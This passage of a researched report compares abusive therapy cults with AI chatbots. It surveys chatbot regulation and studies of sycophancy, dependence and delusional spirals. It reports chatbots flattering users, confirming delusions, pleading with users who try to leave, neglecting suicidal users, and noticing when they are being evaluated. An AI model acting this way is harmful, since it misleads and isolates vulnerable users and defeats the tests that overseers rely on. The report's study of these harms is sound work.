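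New York's definition depends on what the company designed the system to do. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* covers AI "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship". To qualify, the system must remember the user, keep up a dialogue about personal matters and ask emotional questions without prompting. The woman's assistant does the first two, and if it greets her by asking how she feels about last night's argument, it does the third as well. But its maker can reply that it designed the system to assist her, not to simulate a relationship. The law also excludes systems that companies mainly design and market for efficiency, research or technical help.

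If New York's law does apply, the company needs a crisis protocol and must tell her that she is not communicating with a human. Section 1702 requires this notice at the start of each day's conversation and every three hours after that. California requires such a notice for adults only if a reasonable person would be misled. Advocates called this standard vague, according to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025).

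The notices should help users whose chatbot claims to be a real person. They will probably do less to reduce attachment, since Replika users presumably knew they were talking to software and many still mourned when it changed.

| Law | Enforcer and maximum penalty | The woman's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, Public Act 104-0054 | Department of Financial and Professional Regulation; $10,000 per violation | Probably outside |
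| Nevada, AB 406 | Division of Public and Behavioral Health; $15,000 per violation | Outside, unless the company presents it as mental health care |
| Utah, HB 452 | Division of Consumer Protection; $2,500 per violation | Arguable; if inside, privacy and advertising limits and AI notices |
| California, AB 489 | Health licensing boards; court orders and existing remedies | Must not imply that it has a health licence |
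| California, SB 243 | Injured users can sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever is greater | Probably inside; the company needs a crisis protocol |
| New York, companion law | Attorney general; $15,000 per day | Doubtful; if inside, a crisis protocol and regular notices |

On an ordinary night, these six laws would probably not change what the woman reads, except that she might see a reminder that she is talking to AI. California's crisis protocol applies only if she mentions suicide or self-harm. The assistant could agree with her every night that her husband is hopeless and her sister is jealous, and its maker would probably not have broken any of the six laws. A human therapist who did that could face a malpractice suit. The woman could still try to sue the company for negligence or over a defective product, as the families suing OpenAI have done.

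### The wellness label

Most of these laws depend at least partly on how a company describes its product. Illinois and Nevada exempt self-help products that do not claim to offer professional care, so a company can sell "wellness" or "emotional support" with much less legal risk than "therapy". Life coaches in Utah benefit from a similar distinction.

Under federal law, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat a disease. Congress has excluded software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to treating a disease. A company that says its chatbot treats depression may therefore need evidence that satisfies the FDA, while one that promises to help people unwind usually does not.

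When the FDA's outside advisers met in November 2025 to discuss generative AI devices for mental health, the agency had not authorised any. A company with a promising chatbot thus had a reason to make weaker claims about it and skip the clinical trial. Utah's reasonable-person test is harder to avoid by making weaker claims, because it also depends on what users believe.

### What states added in 2026

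Legislators in 37 states had introduced about 126 chatbot bills in 2026 by November, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026) lists new laws in Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Tennessee bans only AI that claims to be a qualified mental health professional. The other four states restrict therapy by AI itself, much as Illinois does. Maine treats a violation as an unfair trade practice.

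California nearly joined them with Senate Bill 903, which would have stopped companies from offering therapy through a companion chatbot. Senator Padilla's office promoted the bill and quoted him as saying that AI "cannot be the professional itself". The bill passed the Senate 40 to 0 and the Assembly 74 to 1, but LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026) records that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September.

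Newsom did sign stronger protections for children. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes Senate Bill 1119, which requires companies to get independent audits of how safe their companion chatbots are for children. A child who suffers actual harm from a violation can sue, or a parent can sue on the child's behalf. Companies must also assess the risks to children and show how they tried to remove them, according to Levy's *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). Unlike most of the 2025 laws, Senate Bill 1119 requires companies to look for harm before anyone reports it.

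New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a law on 28 October that bans 12 kinds of "unsafe" features in companion chatbots for under-18s, including pretending to be human and encouraging self-harm. Companies must check users' ages and offer at least one method that does not need a government identity document (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Penalties can include shutting a chatbot down, which is the closest these laws come to revoking a licence.

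None of this helps the woman with the failing marriage, because she is an adult. Legislators may find it easier to agree on protecting children, and restricting what adults can discuss raises harder questions about their freedom. But most of the known victims of therapy cults were adults. Gluck and Fryc (2026), who compile the tracker, marked only one enacted law, Washington's new one, as dealing with sycophancy.

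### Enforcement under older laws

State attorneys general have relied mainly on laws that existed before chatbots. PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026) lists consumer protection, licensing, privacy and advertising rules among their tools. Pennsylvania, for example, accused Character.AI's owner of practicing medicine without a license.

Eight states, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia, sued OpenAI under consumer protection law on 14 October 2026. All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the states followed an approach that had won $942 million from Meta. OpenAI replied that it had "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted rules that apply to the whole industry.

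Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska had already passed their own chatbot laws. But a new law usually doesn't apply to what a company did before the law took effect, whereas a consumer protection law may have been in force for decades. Consumer protection laws also let a state argue that a company misled the public about safety, without having to prove that its chatbot practised therapy. They could therefore apply to the maker of the woman's assistant, though mainly if the company had made false safety claims.

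Lawsuits can also shape later laws. The legal scholar Clay Calvert argues that Florida's earlier suit against OpenAI shows lawmakers which chatbot behaviour they might ban (Calvert, 2026, *Why Regulate Chatbots?*).

Character.AI's bankruptcy showed the weakness of relying on a company's own promises. Several states had been investigating the company since Megan Garcia's 2024 lawsuit and had identified potential violations of consumer protection and privacy law. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes the states' concern that the company's limits on teenagers were voluntary and that a buyer could reverse them.

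### Federal action

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's owner, to explain how they test companion chatbots and limit harm to children. It used its power to study whole industries, which let it demand answers without accusing anyone of breaking the law. In October 2026 the commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, CBS News reported. That investigation reportedly covers safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies in general, not just companionship.

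Congress had passed no chatbot law by late October 2026. Gluck and Fryc's tracker showed in August that the House had passed one bill, the KIDS Act, and that Senate committees had approved two others, the CHATBOT Act and the Youth AI Privacy Act. All three would require chatbots to disclose that they are not human, though the Youth AI Privacy Act would require this only for minors.

In December 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, including on free speech grounds, according to Nelson Mullins' *New York laws raise the bar in addressing AI safety*. The order cannot repeal a state law by itself. Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) reported that the order had probably contributed to a lawsuit in Colorado, but that the department had otherwise not acted.

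### Emotional dependence in China's draft rules

In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules on humanlike AI that addressed emotional dependence. It told companies not to design products to replace users' social lives or foster dependence. It also asked them to assess how dependent a user had become and step in if the dependence was severe. Companies would have to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use and could not obstruct anyone who wanted to leave.

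Under rules like these, the woman's nightly habit could matter even if she never mentioned suicide and the assistant never claimed a licence. The ban on obstructing users who try to leave would also seem to cover the replies De Freitas and colleagues found in popular companion apps, which plead with users who say goodbye. But to judge how dependent she is, a company has to analyse her private conversations, which is a serious drawback anywhere and a worse one where the government can easily demand the results.

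### Arguments for and against

Supporters of the therapy bans want people in distress to get help from someone qualified and accountable. In the Illinois House Democrats' *Rep. Barbara Hernandez backs AI healthcare reform bill* (2025), Hernandez compared a distressed person who turns to a chatbot to a patient with stomach pain who gets a diagnosis from someone pretending to have medical training. The comparison fits "Emilie", the character that told a Pennsylvania investigator it had a licence, but it fits the woman's assistant much less well because it never pretended to be anything other than an assistant.

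Nevada's social workers campaigned for AB 406. NASW-NV's *AI regulation in Nevada* warned of platforms that offered therapy "without credentials, oversight, or accountability", and of the risk to the integrity of licensed professionals. Social workers compete with these products and so have an interest in the ban, but the false licence numbers show that their complaint is partly justified.

Critics worry that people will lose a source of help. The Reason Foundation's *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* argues that Nevada's law could deny residents a safe and effective new treatment before anyone can develop it. MultiState's *States Have AI Chatbots in Their Crosshairs* points out that people use both specialised and general chatbots as cheap support at any hour, and many of them could not easily afford or find a therapist.

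The bans also affect products built for mental health much more than general assistants. If a specialised chatbot leaves the market, some of its users will probably turn to a general assistant or a companion app. They could be worse off, since the wellbeing app Flourish was the only app in De Freitas and colleagues' study that never manipulated users into staying. One app is not much evidence, and a specialised chatbot could also do more harm if people trust it more. But a ban makes it harder to find out whether specialised chatbots are safer, because companies have less reason to pay for trials of a product they can't sell.

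States have long punished people for claiming a licence they do not have, so AB 489 and Nevada's rules on claims should be fairly easy to defend against the objection about speech. A law that restricts the conversation itself is harder to defend, especially if courts decide that a chatbot's output is protected speech, a question the judge in Garcia's case left open. If Illinois tried to stop a chatbot from telling women how to leave their husbands, it would have to explain why it lets anyone publish a book with the same advice. Its best answer might be that a chatbot, unlike a book, can remember what a woman told it the night before and keep her talking when she wants to stop.

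## What the therapy and chatbot cases share, and where they differ

In both the therapy and chatbot cases, someone in distress came to rely on one adviser and, in many accounts, withdrew from people who might have disagreed. The therapists exploited that reliance for money, labour, sex or control, whereas a chatbot company usually earns about the same from a user its product harms as from one it helps. Experiments show that chatbots that flatter users can change how people judge a quarrel, but the effects over several weeks are small. Researchers have not been able to test what happens to the most vulnerable users over months.

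### Feature by feature

In the table, "documented" means an official finding, an admission, a company's own data or several independent accounts support the feature. "Alleged" means the only support is one side's claims in a lawsuit or a few people's word. "Absent" means none of the accounts described so far mentions the feature.

| Feature | Center for Feeling Therapy and Sullivan Institute | Isaac Herschkopf | Jodi Hildebrandt | ChatGPT | Companion apps |
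|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing dependence | Documented | Documented | Alleged | Documented for some users | Documented for some users |
| Weakened outside ties | Documented | Documented | Alleged | Alleged | Alleged |
| Doubt treated as a symptom | Documented | Absent | Alleged | Absent | Absent |
| Adviser's financial interest | Documented | Documented | Documented | Documented (the company's) | Documented (the company's) |
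| Group pressure | Documented | Absent | Unknown | Absent | Absent |
| Intent to control or exploit | Documented | Documented | Documented for two children, alleged for clients | Alleged | Alleged |
| Physical confinement | Documented at the Center (a patient bound and gagged) | Absent | Documented for a child, absent for clients | Absent | Absent |
| Number of people affected | About 950 patients at the Center, up to 600 at the Institute | Three patients in the state's findings | Two children; number of clients unknown | About 1.2 million a week show possible heightened attachment; number harmed unknown | Over 20 million monthly users of Character.AI; number harmed unknown |
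| Records of what was said | Documented in part (some tapes at the Center) | Absent for some sessions | Unknown | Documented (full transcripts) | Documented (full transcripts) |

The row on doubt suggests a difference in how the influence works. Therapists at the Center often had to overcome a patient's own judgement, and they treated a wish to leave as a sign of illness. A sycophantic chatbot mostly strengthens whatever judgement the user brings to it, so it would be more likely to tell such a patient that leaving was a brave decision.

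Herschkopf, who reportedly stoked his patients' anger at other people, is the closest human parallel to a chatbot that encourages a user's anger. Marty Markowitz's break with his sister gave Herschkopf more control over the Markowitz family's company. A chatbot might encourage the same anger only because the user sounded angry and seemed to want agreement.

### One conversation with a flattering chatbot

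Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 AI models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49 per cent more often than human advisers did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51 per cent of the posts. The models had to answer with only a verdict, so the figure may be different in a normal conversation. Companies have also released newer models since the tests in 2025.

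In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 American adults each talked to GPT-4o about a real quarrel from their past. The researchers randomly assigned them a version that took their side or one that did not. After eight turns, people with the flattering version gave themselves a rating about one point higher, on a seven-point scale, for how right they had been. They were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the answers as better and said they were more likely to use the model again.

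The other two experiments used imagined quarrels and found larger effects. In letters to the other person in the dispute, half of the participants who had received flattering answers apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of the others.

In one experiment, researchers told some people that a human had written the answers and others that an AI had. People trusted the supposed human more, but flattery affected both groups' judgement about equally. Notifying users that they are talking to AI, as New York and California require, may therefore do little to protect them from flattery.

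These experiments probably overstate what flattery alone does. In their 2025 preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues report that they instructed the comparison chatbot in the live conversations to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The one-point gap is therefore between approval and condemnation, and the effect of a balanced answer would probably fall between the two. The researchers acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, and explain that people often read "neutral" answers as approval. They also measured people's intentions straight after a conversation, not whether anyone later made peace with a friend.

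### Several weeks of use

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot, and followed them for three weeks. The researchers asked those with a chatbot to have 12 conversations on subjects such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where uncritical support could do harm.

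People who used the flattering version rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who used the neutral one. They became nearly as willing to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to close friends and family. But they did not spend less time with other people, and satisfaction was an exploratory measure rather than one of the study's main outcomes, so these results only weakly support the idea that chatbots isolate their users.

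The same team ran a separate experiment with 1,099 people and found that, compared with a neutral conversation, one flattering conversation did not make them blame the other person in a conflict or make them worse at seeing the other side. Some of the effect that Cheng and colleagues found may therefore have come from the disapproving chatbot, which could have made people reconsider. The two teams asked different questions, so their results do not contradict each other.

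When another 500 people tried all three versions without labels, 54.6 per cent wanted to continue with the flattering one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say it gave the most useful advice.

Warmth can also create attachment. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted the internal workings of Llama, an open model, to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". The warmer versions' replies included jokes, claims to have feelings and expressions of interest in the user. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults had a five-to-ten-minute conversation every weekday for four weeks.

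At first, people found the warm versions more engaging than the cold ones by 11 points on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to four points. Yet people with the warm versions felt about six points sadder on average when conversations ended, and this sadness grew over the month. The researchers compare this to dependence, in which people keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. They found no benefit to psychological or social health after four weeks.

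However, the sadness also grew among people with the cold versions, and most of the increase came in the final week, when everyone was about to lose access. Part of the increase may have been ordinary reluctance to give up a routine. Attachment was strongest with moderately warm versions, not the warmest. The typical model released in 2025 was on the warm side of the researchers' scale.

A four-week trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI linked heavy chatbot use to loneliness, but it gives less support to worries about chatbots than its early publicity suggested. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. In the revised results, which replace those of March 2025, none of these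 conditions significantly affected loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so it can't show whether they would have been less lonely without one.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026), which surveyed the same people twice, linked sustained AI companionship to less time with other people and, through that, to lower well-being. This fits the worry about isolation better than the three-week trial does, but people who were already losing friends may have turned to a chatbot for company. The evidence of benefit has a similar weakness. During the week-long experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, loneliness also fell in the control group, although on most days it was lower among people who had just talked to a companion.

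None of these trials made an average user resemble a patient at the Center for Feeling Therapy. They could not have tested for that properly, because ethical rules prevent researchers from leaving a suicidal teenager with a flattering chatbot for seven months.

### Signs of lost judgement in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for rarer problems in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The paper defines people as disempowered to the extent that they hold false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that are not truly their own, or act against their values. A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, using Claude models to rate each conversation on a four-level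 scale from "none" to "severe".

About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 per cent) had severe potential for distorted beliefs, such as Claude confirming a delusion. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software development. The moderate level includes regularly asking "what should I do" about significant decisions, so the 8 per cent is not a rate of harm.

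The researchers also looked for signs that harm had already happened. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief. In 0.018 per cent, they seemed to have acted against their own values, often by sending a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, which they then regretted. The researchers consider these figures minimums, since most people who regret a message probably don't go back and tell the chatbot.

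That is plausible, but the figures could also be too high. When an event occurs in one conversation in 5,000, even a very low rate of false alarms can account for much of the total. The researchers compared the software's ratings with human ratings, and more than 95 per cent were within one level of each other. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, and the researchers warn against treating the rates as precise.

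Some patterns resemble the therapy cases. A few users consulted Claude about nearly everything, including whether to shower or eat first. Some therapists required their patients to do this, but these users seem to have started the habit themselves. In other conversations, Claude called a user's partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user to leave. Some of those partners may well have been abusive, but Claude had heard only the user's account.

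In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of approving ratings than average. So did conversations in which users had apparently come to believe something false. Approval was below average only where there were signs that users had acted or judged against their own values, often with regret. People who don't know that a chatbot has misled them have no reason to rate it poorly, just as patients who thought that being hit was treatment had no reason to complain.

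### Delusions and shared beliefs

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, asked ChatGPT a question about pi. According to Michigan Public, it soon told him he was creating a new framework for understanding reality. People who have had such experiences now support one another in a group.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the conversations of 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The researchers read every transcript, and journalists had independently confirmed some of the events. The transcripts are good evidence of what the chatbots wrote, but the participants came forward because they felt harmed, so the study can't show how common such cases are.

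The problem persists in newer models. *DelusionEval* (2026) built 677 test conversations from the transcripts of 18 users and had current chatbots write the next reply. An AI judge found that their replies still showed behaviours typical of delusional spirals. The test is demanding because it gives a model a history in which an earlier chatbot has already gone along with the user. A model might do better if the same person started a new conversation, but people like Brooks got into trouble in long conversations.

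Some users have also formed groups around what chatbots told them. Adele Lopez, a software engineer, named one set of beliefs "spiralism" in an online analysis. Gizmodo describes people on Reddit and Discord who treat their conversations with chatbots as spiritual experiences. The chatbots come from different companies but keep producing the same words, such as "recursion", "resonance" and "lattice", and the symbol of a spiral. According to The Week's *Spiralism is the new cult AI users are falling into*, Lopez thinks chatbot characters persuade users to promote them, which leads other chatbots to produce similar characters.

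The evidence for an organised movement is weak. Both articles rely heavily on Lopez's analysis and a report in *Rolling Stone*, and there is no reliable count of believers. Forum posts don't show who is sincere, who is role-playing and who has pasted in chatbot text. The shared vocabulary could come from models trained on much of the same writing, or from users copying one another's prompts. TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* (2026) reported that researchers still did not know exactly why the themes recur.

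These groups also do not fit the definition of a therapy cult. They have no known leader who lives off the members, and nobody has shown that they control where members live or whom they see. They could still make a delusion harder to escape. A person who doubts what a chatbot says can usually ask a friend, but that helps less if the friend believes the same thing.

### The argument over intent

The best reason to reject the comparison between abusive therapists and chatbots is that the therapists wanted something from their patients. Richard Corriere took patients' money for a ranch, Saul Newton demanded sex, and Herschkopf used his patient's house as his own. These motives led them to plan ahead, keep people from leaving and discredit those who complained. A chatbot does not need money, sex or obedience, and it cannot tie up a patient or lock a door.

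Chatbots also contradict many users. The models that Cheng and colleagues tested did not side with the writer in about half of the Reddit quarrels. In a 2024 experiment by Thomas Costello and two colleagues, conversations with an AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. The researchers had instructed the AI to argue against those beliefs, so the result doesn't show how a chatbot would respond to someone who wants agreement.

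The evidence supports a difference in motive, since no published case shows a chatbot working for months to exploit one user for its own benefit. Physical confinement is a less important difference than it seems, because it was rare even among the therapists' adult clients. Sullivanians went out to work in Manhattan every day, and nothing physically prevented Markowitz from leaving during his almost 30 years with Herschkopf.

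Defenders of the comparison reply that training on users' approval can produce similar behaviour without anyone intending it. OpenAI's April 2025 update showed that this can happen, and the ratings that Sharma and colleagues studied suggest how. A company that trained a model only to earn such ratings would probably reward some conversations that mislead people.

But companies do not have to train models that way. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a scoring system of the kind developers use in training, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to get Claude to take over a user's judgement, generated 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to choose among them. Choosing answers this way did not much raise the share of disempowering ones, as raw user ratings might have, but it did not much lower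 it either.

The claim about commercial incentives has less direct evidence. People prefer flattering chatbots in short tests, and some companion apps send pleading messages to users who try to leave. Companies may therefore have a reason to tolerate such behaviour, but this does not prove that any company chose it for profit. Kirk and colleagues also found that people grew less keen on the warm versions within a month. This suggests that the commercial advantage may fade, which a company would miss if it looked only at first impressions.

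A harmful chatbot may even be harder to leave because it has no selfish motive. The Center's patients revolted over their missing building fund, and Markowitz asked for a break after Herschkopf ignored his operation. A chatbot will not steal its users' money, and it answers whenever they write, so they may never become disillusioned in this way.

### One faulty model, millions of users

About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week when OpenAI released the flattering update over two days. Suppose a faulty model seriously harmed one in 100,000 of them. That would be 5,000 people, more than five times the number of patients at the Center when it closed. This harm rate is invented, and nobody knows the real one, but the example shows why a fault too rare to appear in a trial of 1,000 people can still matter.

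Sharma and colleagues make a similar calculation from their own data. A service with 100 million conversations a day and the same rates as Claude would have about 76,000 conversations a day with severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. Other chatbots could have higher or lower rates, and conversations with this potential don't necessarily cause harm.

Ibrahim and colleagues argue that small effects on each person can add up across hundreds of millions of users. Their argument is a reason to take a slight fall in people's satisfaction with their friends seriously, but it doesn't help estimate how many people a chatbot drives to suicide or psychosis. Neither the trials, which measure small effects on ordinary users, nor the lawsuits, which concern severe harm to a few, give a rate for severe harm.

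A widely used model also makes a second opinion less useful. A client who doubted Herschkopf could have seen another psychiatrist, who would probably have been appalled. Someone who doubts a chatbot's advice and opens a new conversation may get the same model, with the same tendency to agree. A husband and wife could ask it separately about the same quarrel, and each could come away convinced that the other should apologise.

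## Would credentials, testing and supervision work for AI advisers?

Isaac Herschkopf and Joseph Hart had both taught at universities and could probably have passed an examination on the rules they broke. An examination tests what a candidate knows on one day, so it would not have shown how they abused patients over many years. Supervisors look at conduct, but they usually stop once a therapist has a full licence.

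AI developers can test a chatbot in thousands of conversations before release and keep reading its conversations with users afterwards. Whether this would catch harm that develops slowly depends on how long the tests last and who can act on the results.

### Testing knowledge and single replies

The closest AI equivalent of a licensing exam is a test of professional knowledge. *TrustMH-Bench* (2026) scores a model's ethical reasoning from 1 to 5 on each of the five principles in the American Psychological Association's code. *When Support Crosses the Line* (2026) draws its scenarios from Chinese ethics codes and clinical guidelines. These tests can identify a model that doesn't know the rules, but Hart would presumably have done well on them.

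In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (2025), Moore, Grabb and colleagues argued that licensing exams leave out much of what makes therapy good. They instead wrote ten messages that a client with serious symptoms might send, and judged how AI models replied. In one, the client says he is dead and can't understand why everyone treats him normally. None of the general-purpose models they tested told him that he was alive.

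Across the ten messages, the models replied inappropriately at least a fifth of the time. Sixteen human therapists replied appropriately 93 per cent of the time. Five commercial therapy chatbots replied appropriately only about half the time, although the researchers had just ten replies from each.

The same team described fictional people to the models and asked questions such as whether they would work closely with the person. GPT-4o gave stigmatising answers about people with mental health conditions 38 per cent of the time, and the largest Llama model did so 75 per cent of the time. Neither gave such answers about people with ordinary troubles. This is weaker evidence than the replies to clients, because a model's answers to a survey may not match how it treats a user.

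Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues (2025) studied whole sessions in *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice*. Over 18 months, seven trained peer counsellors wrote instructions telling models to follow cognitive behavioural therapy, then tested the instructions in 110 sessions with themselves as clients. Three licensed psychologists judged another 27 sessions, which the researchers had simulated from real transcripts.

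The study identified 15 kinds of ethical violation that persisted despite the instructions. In one case, the chatbot reinforced a client's belief that her father wished she had never been born. When another client said he was lonely and depressed, the chatbot told him it couldn't help and gave him no crisis number. One peer counsellor felt "knowledgeable enough to redirect" a model when it made mistakes, but most clients don't have that knowledge.

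The researchers did not put human counsellors through the same sessions, so the study can't show that the models were worse than trainees. Both studies also used models from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones handle obvious crises much better.

### Why single replies hide slow harm

Herschkopf took about 18 months to separate Marty Markowitz from his sister, and few of his individual remarks would have alarmed an examiner. Similarly, a one-turn test, which gives a model one message and grades the reply, can't detect a gradual change. It also can't detect neglect. If a user mentions feeling suicidal one night and the chatbot never follows up, there is no bad reply to grade.

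*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models with the same 30 messages, one for each day of a month. The imaginary user starts out stressed, isolated and short of sleep, and gradually becomes psychotic. Claude Opus 4.5 began to treat his messages as signs of a possible mental health problem on day 5 and advised him to step away from the chatbot on day 7. GPT-5.1 Instant recognised the problem on day 7 but never advised him to stop talking to it.

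Four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, never recognised it and offered him more emotional support as he got worse. DeepSeek-V3 mentioned professional help only on day 3, so a tester who sampled that day might have passed the model.

Each model had only one such conversation, and the user kept to his script even when he got good advice. The experts also disagree about the right response, and a licensing examiner would face the same disagreement. Sterna and colleagues criticised Claude Haiku 4.5 for treating the user as ill and sending him away as early as day 3, but a chatbot that keeps him talking may reinforce the delusion.

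*DelusionEval* tests models by replaying real transcripts from people who became delusional. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI has since replaced, showed delusional behaviour in 15.6 per cent of its replies, compared with 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o. But replies got worse as conversations got longer. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0 to 41.1 per cent.

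In *Remembering Is Not Enough*, Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026) looked for neglect by a chatbot, a Gemma model with a memory of earlier sessions. They simulated users from chat histories donated by 22 people, ran each simulation for 60 sessions and introduced a crisis halfway through. The chatbot gave clearly bad advice in under 2 per cent of the sessions they rated.

The chatbot left out expected support far more often than it gave bad advice. After a user had expressed suicidal thoughts, it provided none of the help that clinicians required in 59 per cent of sessions, or 31 per cent if the user later brought the crisis up again. Its most common failures were not following up and not suggesting a plan. These percentages may not apply to the leading chatbots, because another model played the users and the Gemma model tested is much smaller than the ones behind those chatbots. Still, a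 test for bad advice alone would have given this chatbot an excellent score.

The largest independent test covers more systems in less depth. In August 2026 the research lab Transluce published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations with 77 model versions. Newer models had improved significantly with users in obvious crisis, but they sometimes struggled with less clear cases, such as role-play about suicide. The conversations averaged roughly 20 messages, so they can catch more than a one-turn test does, but they don't reproduce months of conversation like Adam Raine's with ChatGPT.

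Longer tests therefore fix part of what is wrong with examinations. Nobody can watch a trainee therapist treat the same client through 60 sessions before deciding on a licence, but a developer can quickly simulate 60 sessions between an AI adviser and one user. Scoring the whole conversation, not just the end, helps. *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions* (2026) points out that a final score can't show when a risk first became visible, which a developer needs to know to step in early.

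### Who runs the tests

AI developers do most of their own testing, whereas therapists do not set or mark their own licensing exams. Some of the developers' testing now covers harm that develops slowly. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced tests for emotional reliance. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes a test that more than 80 licensed experts helped to build, covering both emergencies and everyday difficulties such as relationships. But a developer can release a model despite warnings from its expert testers, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

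Outside testers often need the developer's cooperation. The research organisation METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published (METR, 2026). That evaluation concerned software tasks, but similar terms would weaken a test of an AI companion or counsellor, because the public could not be sure that the published results included the worst findings.

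AI companies can also make a test better by cooperating with it. OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymised information about how people talk to their chatbots, which made its simulations more realistic.

Outsiders can try a product without permission once it is public. In October 2026 the child safety group Common Sense Media called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after finding failures in five areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*), but teenagers could already use the product by then.

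Models can also detect some tests and may behave differently in them. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reported more signs that the model detected when it was being evaluated.

### Therabot and human supervision

A supervisor usually hears only a trainee therapist's account of a session, but a chatbot's supervisor can read every word. Researchers at Dartmouth College read every word of the conversations when they tested Therabot in the first randomised trial of a generative AI therapy chatbot.

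In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) recruited 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned participants to use the chatbot Therabot for four weeks or join a waiting list. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports that Therabot users' symptoms fell by an average of 51 per cent for depression, 31 per cent for anxiety and 19 per cent for eating-disorder concerns.

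Some of these people would have improved anyway. But *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (Psychiatric News, 2025) reports that people using Therabot did better than those on the waiting list on all three kinds of symptom. The trial did not compare Therabot with a human therapist or an ordinary chatbot.

It also tested Therabot under unusually close supervision. As Moore and colleagues point out, the researchers excluded people with active suicidal thoughts, mania or psychosis, and used a second model to detect crises. Clinicians reviewed every message Therabot sent and corrected false medical advice. The results are good evidence for a chatbot that works this way with lower-risk clients, but little evidence about one that talks to anyone without supervision. The Dartmouth researchers warned that an unsupervised chatbot could be dangerous in a crisis.

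### What human review would cost

Suppose a clinician takes five minutes to read a conversation and costs $60 an hour, including overheads. Reviewing a million conversations would then take about 83,000 hours and cost $5 million. The table applies these assumptions to a service with a million conversations a day. Halving either the reading time or the hourly cost would halve the total cost.

| Share reviewed | Conversations a day | Clinician hours a day | Cost a year |
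|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000,000 | 83,000 | $1.8 billion |
| One in 10 | 100,000 | 8,300 | $180 million |
| One in 100 | 10,000 | 830 | $18 million |

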